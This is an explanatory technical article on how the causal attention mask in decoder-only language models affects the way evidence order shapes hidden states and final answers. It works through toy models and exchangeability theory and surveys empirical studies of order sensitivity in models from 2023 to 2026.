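# Causal masking and the effect of evidence order in decoder-only language models

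## What does a causal mask do to the evidence that comes first?

A decoder-only language model is a neural network that reads and writes one sequence of text from left to right. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, appends one fragment, and repeats the process with the longer sequence. Most modern large language models have this design, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes. People routinely give such a model several pieces of evidence and ask for a conclusion. For example, they might provide a few documents with a question about them, or a set of test results with a diagnosis to confirm. Each separable piece is an *evidence item*, and the items must appear in the prompt in some order.

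The order of evidence matters inside the network because of one component, the causal mask. The mask keeps the model from using later text when it encodes earlier text, so the model encodes the first evidence item without access to the items that follow. This doesn't settle the harder question of whether the model's conclusion must change with the order.

### Tokens, layers and attention

The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, give "cious", "ing" and "pre" as typical fragments, while a common word such as "is" is often a single token. For each token the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers that it learned in training. It also needs a *positional encoding*, which marks each token's place in the sequence. The original design adds a second vector that depends only on the position number.

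These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which takes in one vector per token and returns an updated vector for each. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design as the transformer and gave its decoder six layers; later models have dozens. A token's vector at a given layer is its *hidden state* at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final prompt token, called the *answer position*, into probabilities for the first output token.

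In each layer, an attention step lets a token's vector take in information from other tokens. A feed-forward step then applies the same function to each vector separately. Information therefore moves between tokens only in the attention step.

Attention works by matching. From each hidden state $h_i$ the layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each by multiplying $h_i$ with a learned matrix. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of context would help to interpret the token, the key encodes what the token has to offer, and the value is the content that other tokens can take from it. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, a guide for developers, uses the phrase "she sat by the river bank": the query of "bank" matches the key of "river", and the value of "river" moves the hidden state of "bank" towards water and away from money. In a decoder-only model the arithmetic, in the notation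 of Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^{\top} k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m=1}^{i}\exp(q_i^{\top} k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and $o_i$ is the resulting mixture of values. The causal mask is the upper limit of $i$ on both sums.

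### The mask and what follows from it

Implementations usually compute all positions together and write the limit as a matrix $M$ that they add to the scores:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V, \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & j \le i \\ -\infty & j > i \end{cases}$$

The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, one row per token. The softmax exponentiates each score and rescales every row to sum to one. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, every later token receives a weight of exactly zero. For four tokens the weights look like this:

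$$\begin{pmatrix} a_{11} & 0 & 0 & 0\\ a_{21} & a_{22} & 0 & 0\\ a_{31} & a_{32} & a_{33} & 0\\ a_{41} & a_{42} & a_{43} & a_{44}\end{pmatrix}$$

The causal mask is a lower triangular matrix. Row $i$ shows which tokens token $i$ can attend to, and the first token can attend only to itself.

One might suspect that a deep network finds a way around this, with information from the end of the prompt reaching the beginning through intermediate tokens. It cannot, and the proof takes one step per layer. Write $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. Before the first layer, $h_t^{(0)}$ depends on token $x_t$ and its position number alone. Now suppose that after some layer every hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones. In the next layer, attention at position $t$ combines a query from position $t$ with keys and values from positions 1 to $t$. All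 of these derive from hidden states that contain nothing later than token $t$, so their mixture contains nothing later either. Every other operation in the network, as Kwon and colleagues point out, acts on each position independently. Hence, at every layer,

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = F_t^{(\ell)}(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_t).$$

Information from token 9 cannot reach token 4, even indirectly through other tokens, because any route would include at least one leftward step, and the mask blocks those at every layer. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) expresses this in terms of derivatives. The matrix of derivatives of each hidden state with respect to each input token is triangular, so changing a later token has no effect on an earlier hidden state.

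Two prompts with the same first hundred tokens therefore have the same hidden states at those positions, whatever comes afterwards. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sentences "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings". The model's representation of "She loves summer" is identical in both.

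### Why designers accept the restriction

The mask makes training efficient. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and the mask lets it do this at every position in one pass over a text. The output at position $t$ is a prediction of token $t+1$ from tokens 1 to $t$. Without the mask, the model could copy token $t+1$ from the input. During this kind of training, the model conditions on the true earlier tokens rather than its own predictions, which is called teacher forcing. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) describes how this lets the model learn from all positions in a single pass. The original motive was speed, because the recurrent networks that transformers replaced had to finish one position before starting the next, and Vaswani and colleagues wanted to remove that bottleneck.

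The second benefit of the mask is that it reduces the computation needed to generate text. Because a new token cannot alter any earlier hidden state, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay valid, and the model can store them and compute only those of the new token. This store, called the *KV cache*, can be large. Kwon and colleagues put it at 800 kilobytes per token for one model with 13 billion parameters. *ENTP* (Ewer, Chae and colleagues, 2024) compares a decoder-only model with one that drops the mask and recomputes everything for each new token. The work per token grows in proportion to the sequence length $n$ with the mask and to $n^2$ without it, so the work for a whole sequence grows as $n^2$ with the mask and $n^3$ without it.

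Commercial services extend the reuse across separate requests. OpenAI keeps the keys and values of a prompt's beginning and, on most of its recent models, charges a tenth of the normal input price for that text when a later request starts with it. The match has to be exact, and any change makes the stored states after it unusable. A developer who swaps two documents in a long prompt therefore loses the stored states from the first swapped document onwards.

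Despite these two benefits, a model doesn't need the restriction to answer a prompt. The whole prompt is available before the model begins to answer, so letting the prompt's first token attend to its last would not reveal any of the output. Ewer and colleagues therefore call the constraint on earlier tokens artificial.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt contains two statements, "The sensor read 40" and "The sensor reports Fahrenheit", and each word is one token for simplicity. The prompt has eight tokens in either order, but the order changes which other tokens each one can attend to.

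| Token | Reading first, unit second | Unit first, reading second |
|---|---|---|
| The (reading) | itself | the unit sentence and itself |
| sensor (reading) | The sensor | the unit sentence, The sensor |
| read | The sensor read | the unit sentence, The sensor read |
| **40** | **The sensor read 40** | **all eight tokens** |
| The (unit) | the reading sentence and itself | itself |
| sensor (unit) | the reading sentence, The sensor | The sensor |
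| reports | the reading sentence, The sensor reports | The sensor reports |
| **Fahrenheit** | **all eight tokens** | **The sensor reports Fahrenheit** |

Forty degrees Fahrenheit is about 4 °C, while forty degrees Celsius is a heatwave. When the unit comes first, the hidden state of "40" can already represent a cold day. When the reading comes first, changing the later "Fahrenheit" to "Celsius" leaves the hidden state of "40" unchanged at every layer. The model has to combine the number and unit at "Fahrenheit" or a later token. If a question such as "Was it a hot day?" follows, its tokens can attend to both the number and the unit in either order, so no information is lost.

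Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, measured how much such states change with position. They gave models ten worked examples, moved the first one step by step towards the end while keeping the others in order, and compared the final hidden state of one token in the moved example across positions. In Llama2-chat-7B, a decoder-only model, the average similarity between two positions fell as low as about 0.55 (1 would mean identical), and the state at the front differed most from the rest. In Flan-T5-XL, whose input tokens can all attend to one another, the average similarity typically stayed above 0.90. One would expect this contrast from the mask, but the comparison does not isolate the mask's effect, because the two models also differ in training and positional encoding, and moving an example changes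 its position number as well as which tokens it can attend to.

A causal mask means that early evidence is encoded with little context, but every later token can attend to it. The last token has the most context, but no other token can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* concludes from this pattern of connections that information flow favours earlier positions. The architecture alone is not enough to tell whether early evidence's lack of context or its wider availability will matter more in a given task.

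### When order should make no difference

A model's sensitivity to order is a fault only when order should not matter. Evidence is *order-free* when its order carries no information, so an ideal reasoner reaches the same conclusion from any arrangement. Statisticians call such data exchangeable. In *Improving Input-label Mapping with Demonstration Replay for In-context Learning*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2023) distinguish the words of a sentence, which depend on their order, from worked examples in a prompt, which have no inherent order.

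Bayes' rule, the benchmark here, gives the same final probability whatever order the evidence comes in. Suppose a hypothesis starts at odds of 1:1. One item of evidence is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 4. Another is half as likely, a ratio of 1/2. If the favourable item comes first, the odds go to 4:1 (a probability of 80 per cent) and then to 2:1 (67 per cent). If the unfavourable item comes first, the odds go to 1:2 (33 per cent) and then also to 2:1, because multiplying the ratios in a different order gives the same product.

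The items need not be independent of each other. That the sensor reports Fahrenheit is no evidence about the weather by itself, but it changes how much the number 40 is worth. In general, for items $A$ and $B$ and likelihood ratios $\mathrm{LR}$,

$$\mathrm{LR}(A)\cdot \mathrm{LR}(B \mid A) \;=\; \mathrm{LR}(B)\cdot \mathrm{LR}(A \mid B),$$

since both sides equal the likelihood ratio of the two items together. A person who hears the reading first may guess at a hot day and take it back on learning the unit. A person who hears the unit first has nothing to take back. They should still end in agreement.

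The order of evidence often carries information. "The sensor read 40. Then a technician switched it to Fahrenheit" leaves the unit of the reading in doubt, but if the switch comes first, the reading is in Fahrenheit. A correction cancels an earlier statement, and a rash that appeared before a patient took a drug is not evidence that the drug caused it. Order can also carry information that the text doesn't state, as when search results are listed by relevance. A model would be right to change its answer when evidence like this is reordered, so a fair test needs items without dates or cross-references, presented in random order.

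### Two kinds of order dependence

*Internal order dependence* is a difference in hidden states when the same evidence appears in another order. Reordering changes what each token can attend to in every decoder-only model, and the states will differ in any model that uses context. *Answer order dependence* is a difference in the model's output probabilities or accuracy under the same reordering. The architecture does not guarantee this second difference, since a model can have different states for "40" in the two orders and still give the same probability of a hot day. A model with a causal mask can provably give answers that do not depend on order.

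Springer and colleagues tested whether hidden states from Mistral-7B, a decoder-only model, could be used to identify which of two sentences was closer in meaning to a third. All three sentences began alike, and the wrong candidate diverged only in its second half. Averaging the states of all tokens worked badly because the early states were nearly identical across sentences, which inflated the measured similarity. Using only the last token's state, which can draw on the whole sentence, worked well, but accuracy collapsed when the researchers appended a single random token to each sentence.

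Testing whether a model's answer depends on evidence order requires measuring its output. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) places the same short piece of evidence at position 1, 4, 7 or 10 among neutral filler, which stays in a fixed order, and records the probability the model gives in its answer. If order had no effect, this probability would be the same for all four positions. In four of the model variants, the evidence shifted the probability more when it came first. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) uses a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for estimating an unknown function from a few data points, as a control. Given a fixed set of observations, the Gaussian process reached the same final state regardless of their order, but the language model did not.

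A model could pass such a test without reasoning well, for example by ignoring all evidence and always answering 50 per cent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in a prompt, and sensitivity to order is only one way to violate it.

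## Must the final answer depend on the order of the evidence?

A causal mask makes hidden states depend on the order of the evidence, but the model's final answer can still be almost unaffected by that order. Some researchers come close to calling the whole model order-dependent by construction. Xiang and colleagues attribute the order sensitivity they measured to the mask. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, describe the masked input to their own model as "not exchangeable by construction", yet they also found that reordering this input barely changed the model's predictions. A few small calculations show how both can be true.

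### One layer of attention

In a model with one layer, a causal mask and no positional encoding, reordering the evidence tokens does not change the answer if the prompt ends with a fixed token at which the model answers. This last token can attend to the whole prompt, so its attention output is a weighted sum of the values of all the tokens. Without positional encoding, neither a token's value nor its match with the last token's query depends on its position. Reordering the evidence therefore only reorders the terms of the sum, which leaves the attention output unchanged. The feed-forward step then acts on this one vector, so the output probabilities are unchanged too.

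Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, compares the sequences a, b, c and b, a, c. In a one-layer model without positional encodings, the first position can use only "a" in one sequence and only "b" in the other, while the last position can use the same three tokens in both. The order of the tokens therefore affects the model's internal representations at earlier positions but not its final answer.

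This property is desirable when the order of the evidence is irrelevant, but it is a defect in tasks where order matters. *Position Coupling* (2024), a study of how transformers learn arithmetic, proves that a one-layer model of this kind predicts the same next token for any two prompts that contain the same tokens and end with the same token. If every digit is a token, the model must begin its answers to "12+30=" and "21+30=" with the same digit, although the sums are 42 and 51.

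### Two layers of attention

A second layer can make the answer depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose evidence items A and B are single tokens with values 1 and 0. In layer one, each evidence token takes the mean of the values it can attend to, including its own. In layer two, the answer position takes the mean of the two results.

| Prompt | First item after layer one | Second item after layer one | Answer |
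|---|---|---|---|
| A then B, with the mask | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| B then A, with the mask | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Either order, without the mask | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The earlier item gets more weight because it enters the answer twice. It makes up all of the first result and half of the second, for a total weight of ¾. The later item makes up only half of the second result, which leaves it with ¼. With $n$ items, the weight of item $j$ is

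$$w_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=j}^{n}\frac{1}{m},$$

so among ten items the first has about 29 per cent of the weight and the last has 1 per cent.

In the general case, according to Irie, each attention layer on its own processes a set, but a stack of masked layers can process a sequence because the second layer receives vectors that already reflect which tokens came before which. Masked models can carry position information without a positional encoding in the same way, a possibility that *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) discusses.

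*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) applies the same averaging to networks of any depth. Before training, a network's queries and keys are random, so on average attention spreads evenly over the available tokens, as in the toy model. A single layer favours no position, but each further layer shifts influence towards earlier tokens. In the two-item example, a third layer of averaging would raise the first item's weight from ¾ to ⅞. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) likewise finds that causal masking biases deep networks towards earlier positions.

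Real transformers also have *residual connections*, which add a token's existing vector to whatever the attention step brings in. Chowdhury shows that these give the final token a strong influence, so an untrained network gives more weight to both ends of the prompt than to the middle. He presents this bias as a starting point that training can in principle overcome. Training can make attention depend on what the tokens contain, whereas the toy model's weights are fixed and equal.

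### The same mask with an order-free answer

A different choice of weights removes the order effect without changing the mask. The evidence tokens still average in layer one, but the answer position now also attends to A and B in that layer, while their vectors still hold the raw values 1 and 0, and takes the mean, 0.5. In layer two it takes nothing from the other tokens, and its residual connection carries the 0.5 forward, so the result is 0.5 in either order.

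After layer one, the hidden states of the evidence tokens are still 1 and 0.5 in one order and 0 and 0.5 in the other. The model's internal states therefore depend on the order, but the model does not use the vectors that differ to compute the answer.

The construction can still work with positional encoding. Many current models use a rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. If the query at the answer position is zero, rotating it leaves it zero, so all its attention scores are zero and every token gets equal weight.

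Between these two designs lies a continuous range. Return to the first toy model and let each evidence token keep a share $1-\alpha$ of its own value and take a share $\alpha$ from the layer-one mean. The answers become

$$\text{A then B: } \tfrac12+\tfrac{\alpha}{4}, \qquad \text{B then A: } \tfrac12-\tfrac{\alpha}{4}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the answers for the two orders differ by 0.5, as in the table. With $\alpha = 0.1$ they differ by 0.05, and with $\alpha = 0$ they agree. The mask is the same in all three cases. It guarantees internal order dependence in any model whose evidence tokens incorporate context, but the size of the answer order dependence depends on the weights.

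Still, we can't expect a trained language model to agree exactly across different orderings of the same evidence. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in a standard decoder-only model, for almost all weights, any two different prompts produce different hidden states at the last token. This includes two prompts that present the same evidence in different orders.

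The proof treats the squared distance between the two prompts' last-token states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with no volume. A single setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different states rules out the first possibility. Random initialisation then has zero probability of choosing weights in the zero-volume set, and the proof shows that gradient descent does not move the weights into it. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts that shared a state.

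The order-free construction above is one of these exceptions, since it needs certain weights to be exactly zero. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum size for the difference, so two orderings could produce last-token states that differ only in the sixth decimal place and answers that no user could tell apart. The theorem also doesn't show that the difference comes from the mask, because the models it covers have positional encodings as well.

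### Evidence whose parts interact

Reading the raw evidence directly works best when each item makes a fixed contribution and the contributions add up. Independent evidence has this form under Bayes' rule because likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. The ratios of 4 and ½ from the earlier example contribute log 4 and log ½ in either order. An answer position could combine such terms in one step, and no item's encoding would need information from another item.

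Other evidence cannot be combined by adding a fixed contribution from each item. Suppose that two switches control a staircase lamp, which is on when both are up or both are down. One item of evidence gives the position of the hall switch, and the other gives the position of the landing switch. Let $f$ and $g$ be their contributions, with a positive total meaning "on" and a negative total meaning "off". The lamp is on in two cases, so $f(\text{up})+g(\text{up})$ and $f(\text{down})+g(\text{down})$ must be positive. It is off in the other two, so $f(\text{up})+g(\text{down})$ and $f(\text{down})+g(\text{up})$ must be negative. But adding up each pair gives the same four terms, whose sum cannot be both positive and negative, so no fixed contributions give the right answer in all four cases.

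The model could still reach an order-free answer here, but only by doing more work after the sum. If "up" counts as 1 and "down" as 0, the mean is 1 or 0 when the lamp is on and 0.5 when it is off, and a feed-forward step at the answer position can tell these apart. This becomes harder with more evidence. With twenty statements about several lamps, the model has to match each switch to its lamp and combine all the statements at the answer position. Combining related statements as the model reads them would be natural, but it brings back the asymmetry, because only the later statement can take in the earlier one. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves the related result that decoder-only models built from attention alone cannot in general restore a scrambled sequence to its original order.

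Real evidence items also contain many tokens, and the words within each item have an order. To stay unaffected by the order of the items, a model would have to let the words in each item attend to one another but not to the other items. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) imposes this separation with a different mask and different position numbers, whereas an ordinary decoder-only model would have to learn it.

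### Models trained on order-free data

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have studied this question with small transformers that learn from numbers instead of text. Each model receives a series of observations from an unknown process and predicts the next one. The data are exchangeable, so every ordering of the same observations is equally likely.

One response has been to build order-freedom into the architecture. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024), for example, proposes a transformer with no positional encoding and a special attention mask. Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, prove that masks of this kind achieve less than their designers assumed. When all past observations can attend to one another, the prediction of the next one is the same for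 every ordering $\pi$ of the past:

$$P(Y_{t+1}\mid Y_{\pi(1)},\ldots,Y_{\pi(t)}) = P(Y_{t+1}\mid Y_1,\ldots,Y_t).$$

They call this conditional permutation invariance. Full exchangeability also requires that a prediction should not change on average when one more observation arrives.

In their counterexample, every observation is 0 or 1. Under the model, the first two observations, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, are independent, and each is 1 with probability ⅔. The third is 0 with probability $(Y_1+Y_2)/2$. Swapping the first two observations never changes the prediction of the third, so the model has conditional permutation invariance. But the sequence 1, 1, 0 has probability 4/9, while 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1 each have probability 1/9, even though all three contain the same observations.

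Conditional permutation invariance is enough for a single question about a fixed body of evidence, because it means the answer does not depend on the order of the evidence. The gap that Mittal and colleagues identify matters when a model makes a series of predictions and adds each outcome to its evidence.

They also compared the two designs by training four-layer models, identical except for their masks, on randomly generated curves. On sequences no longer than those in training, the causal model predicted about as well as the invariant one. On longer sequences it did about 10 per cent better, and it needed up to 20 per cent less training. These results don't directly measure order dependence, but they give no sign that the causal mask made predictions worse on order-free data.

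Mortimer, Diaconu and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Transformer Neural Processes*, work out what order dependence costs. Let $q$ be the probability that a model assigns to a whole sequence, $\hat q$ the average of that probability over all orderings, and $p$ the true probability. If the data are exchangeable, then

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = D(\hat q\,\|\,p) + D(q\,\|\,\hat q),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The last term, which they call the KL gap, is the accuracy that the model loses by treating orderings differently. In the example of zeros and ones, averaging gives each of the three sequences a probability of 2/9, and the KL gap is about 0.15.

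Mortimer and colleagues then compared a causally masked model with one whose predictions do not depend on the order of its context. Each model started with 20 points on a curve and predicted 40 more, receiving the true value after every prediction. The two models had comparable KL gaps. Mortimer and colleagues attribute most of the inconsistency to the way predictions changed as the context grew, a problem both models share. The KL gap includes both this problem and ordinary order dependence, so similar gaps do not show that the masked model would give the same answer for every ordering of a fixed context.

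Zhu and colleagues tested that more directly. They trained a small version of GPT-2, an early decoder-only language model, on numerical data with a full causal mask and a rotary positional encoding. The model received 20 background datasets of 50 points each, followed by 20 points from a new dataset, and had to predict a yes-or-no outcome. For each of 60 test cases, they shuffled the background material ten times and compared the predictions.

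Shuffling the order of the datasets produced an average divergence of 0.0002 between two predictions, and shuffling the points within datasets produced one of 0.0001. For a prediction near 50 per cent, 0.0002 corresponds to a difference of about one percentage point. The model's average divergence from a near-exact Bayesian calculation was 0.005, at least 25 times as large, so order accounted for little of its remaining error.

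Training probably explains this result. When the data are exchangeable, averaging a model's probabilities over all orderings can never worsen its expected training loss, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Any order dependence can therefore add to the loss, and training can adjust the weights to reduce this added loss. Training on ordinary text does not discourage order dependence in the same way, because the order of sentences usually carries information.

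## How much do models' conclusions change when the same evidence is reordered?

Language models trained on ordinary text change their answers when the same evidence comes in a different order. The change ranges from a fraction of a percentage point in one recent frontier model to more than 40 points in some models from 2023. The range is wide partly because newer models are less sensitive to order, and partly because the experiments reorder different things. Moving one self-contained item up or down a list has a small effect, but scrambling premises that build on one another can have a large one.

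### Moving one item through a list

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* comes close to isolating the effect of order by moving one piece of evidence through neutral filler. In its benchmark, EDB-Bio, models estimate how probable a biological hypothesis is, for example that a drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in a particular line of cancer cells. The evidence consists of short summaries of related experiments. The position test places a highly relevant summary that supports the hypothesis 1st, 4th, 7th or 10th in a list of ten. The test covered 256 hypotheses in each of three fields: drug responses, gene-knockout screens and genetic association studies.

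The results are in decibans, a unit that I. J. Good and Alan Turing introduced for the weight of evidence. A probability $p$ corresponds to

$$L(p) = 10\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

decibans, so ten decibans multiply the odds by 10 and one deciban multiplies them by about 1.26. If $p_k$ is the model's stated probability with the key item at place $k$, the reported shift is

$$L(p_1) - \tfrac13\left[L(p_4)+L(p_7)+L(p_{10})\right].$$

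A positive value means that the item counts for more when it comes first.

| Model | Reasons in text before answering | Shift (dB) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0 (classifier) | no | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 |
| Qwen3 (non-thinking) | no | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 |
| Qwen3 (thinking) | yes | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 |
| Ibis0 (non-thinking) | no | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | yes | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 |
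| Claude Opus 5 | yes | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 |
| Ibis0 (thinking) | yes | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 |

Qwen3 is an open model with 30 billion parameters, and the Ibis0 models are versions of it that the researchers trained further on this benchmark. The test also included two frontier models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows no clear shift, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gives the item slightly less weight when it comes first.

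These shifts are small. If a model gives a probability of 50 per cent when the item comes later, a shift of +1.01 decibans raises it to about 56 per cent when the item comes first, and a shift of −0.27 lowers it to about 48 per cent. The classifier, which outputs a probability directly instead of writing one, had the largest shift. It also made the best forecasts by the benchmark's overall score, so a model can forecast well and still be affected by the order of the evidence.

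Writing out reasoning before the answer (chain of thought) lowered the shift by about half a deciban. In Qwen3 the reduction was 0.49 decibans, with an interval that only just excludes zero (0.01 to 0.96). Comparing the two text-writing Ibis0 models gives a similar but more precise estimate of 0.45 decibans (0.36 to 0.54). In that comparison, the shift passed zero, so the model that reasoned first leaned slightly towards later items.

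A model can be sensitive to order and still have an average near zero, because the shifts would cancel if the front position raised the probability for half the hypotheses and lowered it equally for the rest. The statistic compares first place with the other three places combined. For Ibis0 (non-thinking), the item had as much influence in last place as in first, so comparing only those two places would have shown no difference.

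The same researchers also tested how models combine evidence. They gave models a supporting result, a constructed opposite result, and then both together, averaging over the two orders to cancel order effects. The shifts in belief from the separate results should add up to the shift from seeing both, but the sum was off by 7.54 decibans in Qwen3 without reasoning and by 1.55 in Claude Opus 5. In both models, this discrepancy was much larger than the effect of changing the evidence's position.

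### Observations that all count

*Elicitation Matters* tested models on a task where every observation is relevant to the answer, unlike the position test, where only one item matters much. The models had to infer an unknown curve from a few points and predict its value elsewhere. They saw the same points with the most informative first, the least informative first, or in random order, and the study recorded their accuracy and confidence after each point.

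The language models' confidence typically fell as data points came in and then recovered. It was lowest early in the sequence when the informative points came first, and late in the sequence when they came last. In the latter case, the model stayed confident for longer in a guess it had barely revised. The Gaussian process used for comparison became steadily more certain in every order and, unlike the language models, always ended in the same state.

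The main results describe when the dip occurs more than how large the final disagreement is, so they show that the endpoint can depend on order but not how much. The study tested models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, including GPT-4o, without a chain of thought, so it provides limited evidence about current models that reason before answering.

### Premises that build on one another

Much larger effects appear in logical deduction. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave models rules made of invented words ("If fum, then wozz"), some facts about a person called Alice, and a conclusion to prove. Every conclusion was provable, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole written proof was valid. They then varied the order of the rules and scored each order by how closely it matched the order in which the proof uses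 them, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the exact reverse. A score near 0 means the order is close to random.

The table gives accuracy on problems whose proofs need 12 rules, with no irrelevant rules added.

| Model | 1 (proof order) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 (reverse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 59.5% | 57.5% |
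| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

All four models did best in proof order, but the worst order varied by model. Adding irrelevant rules lowered accuracy and widened the accuracy gaps between orders. The most common error was an invented fact. PaLM 2-L made this error in 8.5 per cent of answers in proof order and 30 per cent in reverse order. Chen and colleagues observe that the models tended to apply rules in the order of the prompt, and when the next rule did not yet apply, they sometimes made up the fact it needed.

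The same study reordered sentences in 220 school arithmetic problems. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1 to 85.0 per cent and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3 to 51.8 per cent. These drops probably overstate the effect of an arbitrary reordering, because the researchers searched for an order that made a model fail and used it as a guide when writing the new version.

In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills. After getting home, he uses half of the remaining bills to pay a bill, then triples his money and changes it all into 5-dollar bills. The problem states only after these steps that he lost ten bills on the way home. Because the loss happened before he got home, he arrived with 40 bills, kept 20 after paying, and ended with $1,200, or 240 five-dollar bills. One model subtracted the ten bills at the end and got 290. All the models that Chen and colleagues tested solved the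 original version, and all of them failed on this one.

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Verbalization*, propose as a general rule that problems are easier for a model when information appears in the order the solution uses it. The idea came from a pilot test with Befunge, a programming language whose instructions can run from right to left. GPT-4o predicted the output of programs most accurately when they ran only from left to right, and much less accurately when they started from the right or changed direction several times. These were different programs, so the pilot suggests the rule but doesn't test the effect of reordering the same evidence.

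In a closer test, the researchers took mathematics problems at three levels of difficulty and had GPT-4o rewrite each one twice, once with the given quantities in the order of a reference solution and once in exactly the reverse order. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 15 attempts per problem. Matching the solution's order raised accuracy in every setting. Reversing that order tended to lower accuracy, but by a smaller amount, and in two settings the models did slightly better on the reversed versions than on the originals.

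This imbalance may arise partly because an aligned problem lists the quantities in the order the solution uses them, which hints at what to do next. The gain from alignment could come from that hint, so it doesn't necessarily show that the original order harmed the model. The same applies to the proof order in Chen and colleagues' experiment. An ideal reasoner wouldn't need the hint, but any reasoner with limited time can use rules more easily in proof order than in shuffled order.

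Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to models' habit of mentioning things in the order of the prompt. To measure this habit separately from mathematical skill, they gave 12 models 300 nonsense problems each and compared the order of the made-up terms in the prompt and in the response. A score of 0 meant that the model had kept to the prompt's order. Scores ranged from 0.425 for Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, to 0.788 for a Qwen3 reasoning model, and models with higher scores ranked better at coding and mathematics on a public leaderboard (correlations of about 0.85). But the models also differ in size, age and training, so these correlations don't establish that the habit causes the errors. Fine-tuning on misaligned problems to reduce the habit raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics from 38.9 to 44.4 per cent but lowered that of Mixtral from 29.6 to 20.4 per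 cent.

### Newer models and models that reason first

Most of the large drops come from models that are now several generations old. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) tested newer models on queues of 4 to 1,024 people. The prompt lists who stands directly in front of whom, in random order, and asks about the two people at the ends. Shuffling the list again changed the accuracy of the GPT models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, by at most 1.4 points. Rewording "Amy is in front of Bob" as "Bob is behind Amy" throughout lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5, so phrasing mattered far more than order.

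This result is encouraging, but the test is easier than Chen and colleagues'. Both orders were random, so it doesn't compare a helpful order with an unhelpful one. A model can also answer the question from a single premise about a person at one end. Average accuracy can stay stable even when individual answers change. When Jiang and Zhai combined shuffling with partial rewording, GPT-5-mini scored 70 per cent on the original prompts and 72 per cent on the altered ones, yet it got only one version right in about a third of the pairs.

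Reasoning before answering removed most of that inconsistency in GPT-5.4. The model was right on both versions or wrong on both in 79.2 per cent of pairs without reasoning, and in 99.4 per cent at high reasoning effort. In a separate test with 2,048 people, however, its accuracy at high effort was 94 per cent on the original prompts and 65 per cent on the altered ones. That test also generated its prompts differently, and neither comparison separates the effect of premise order from the effect of wording.

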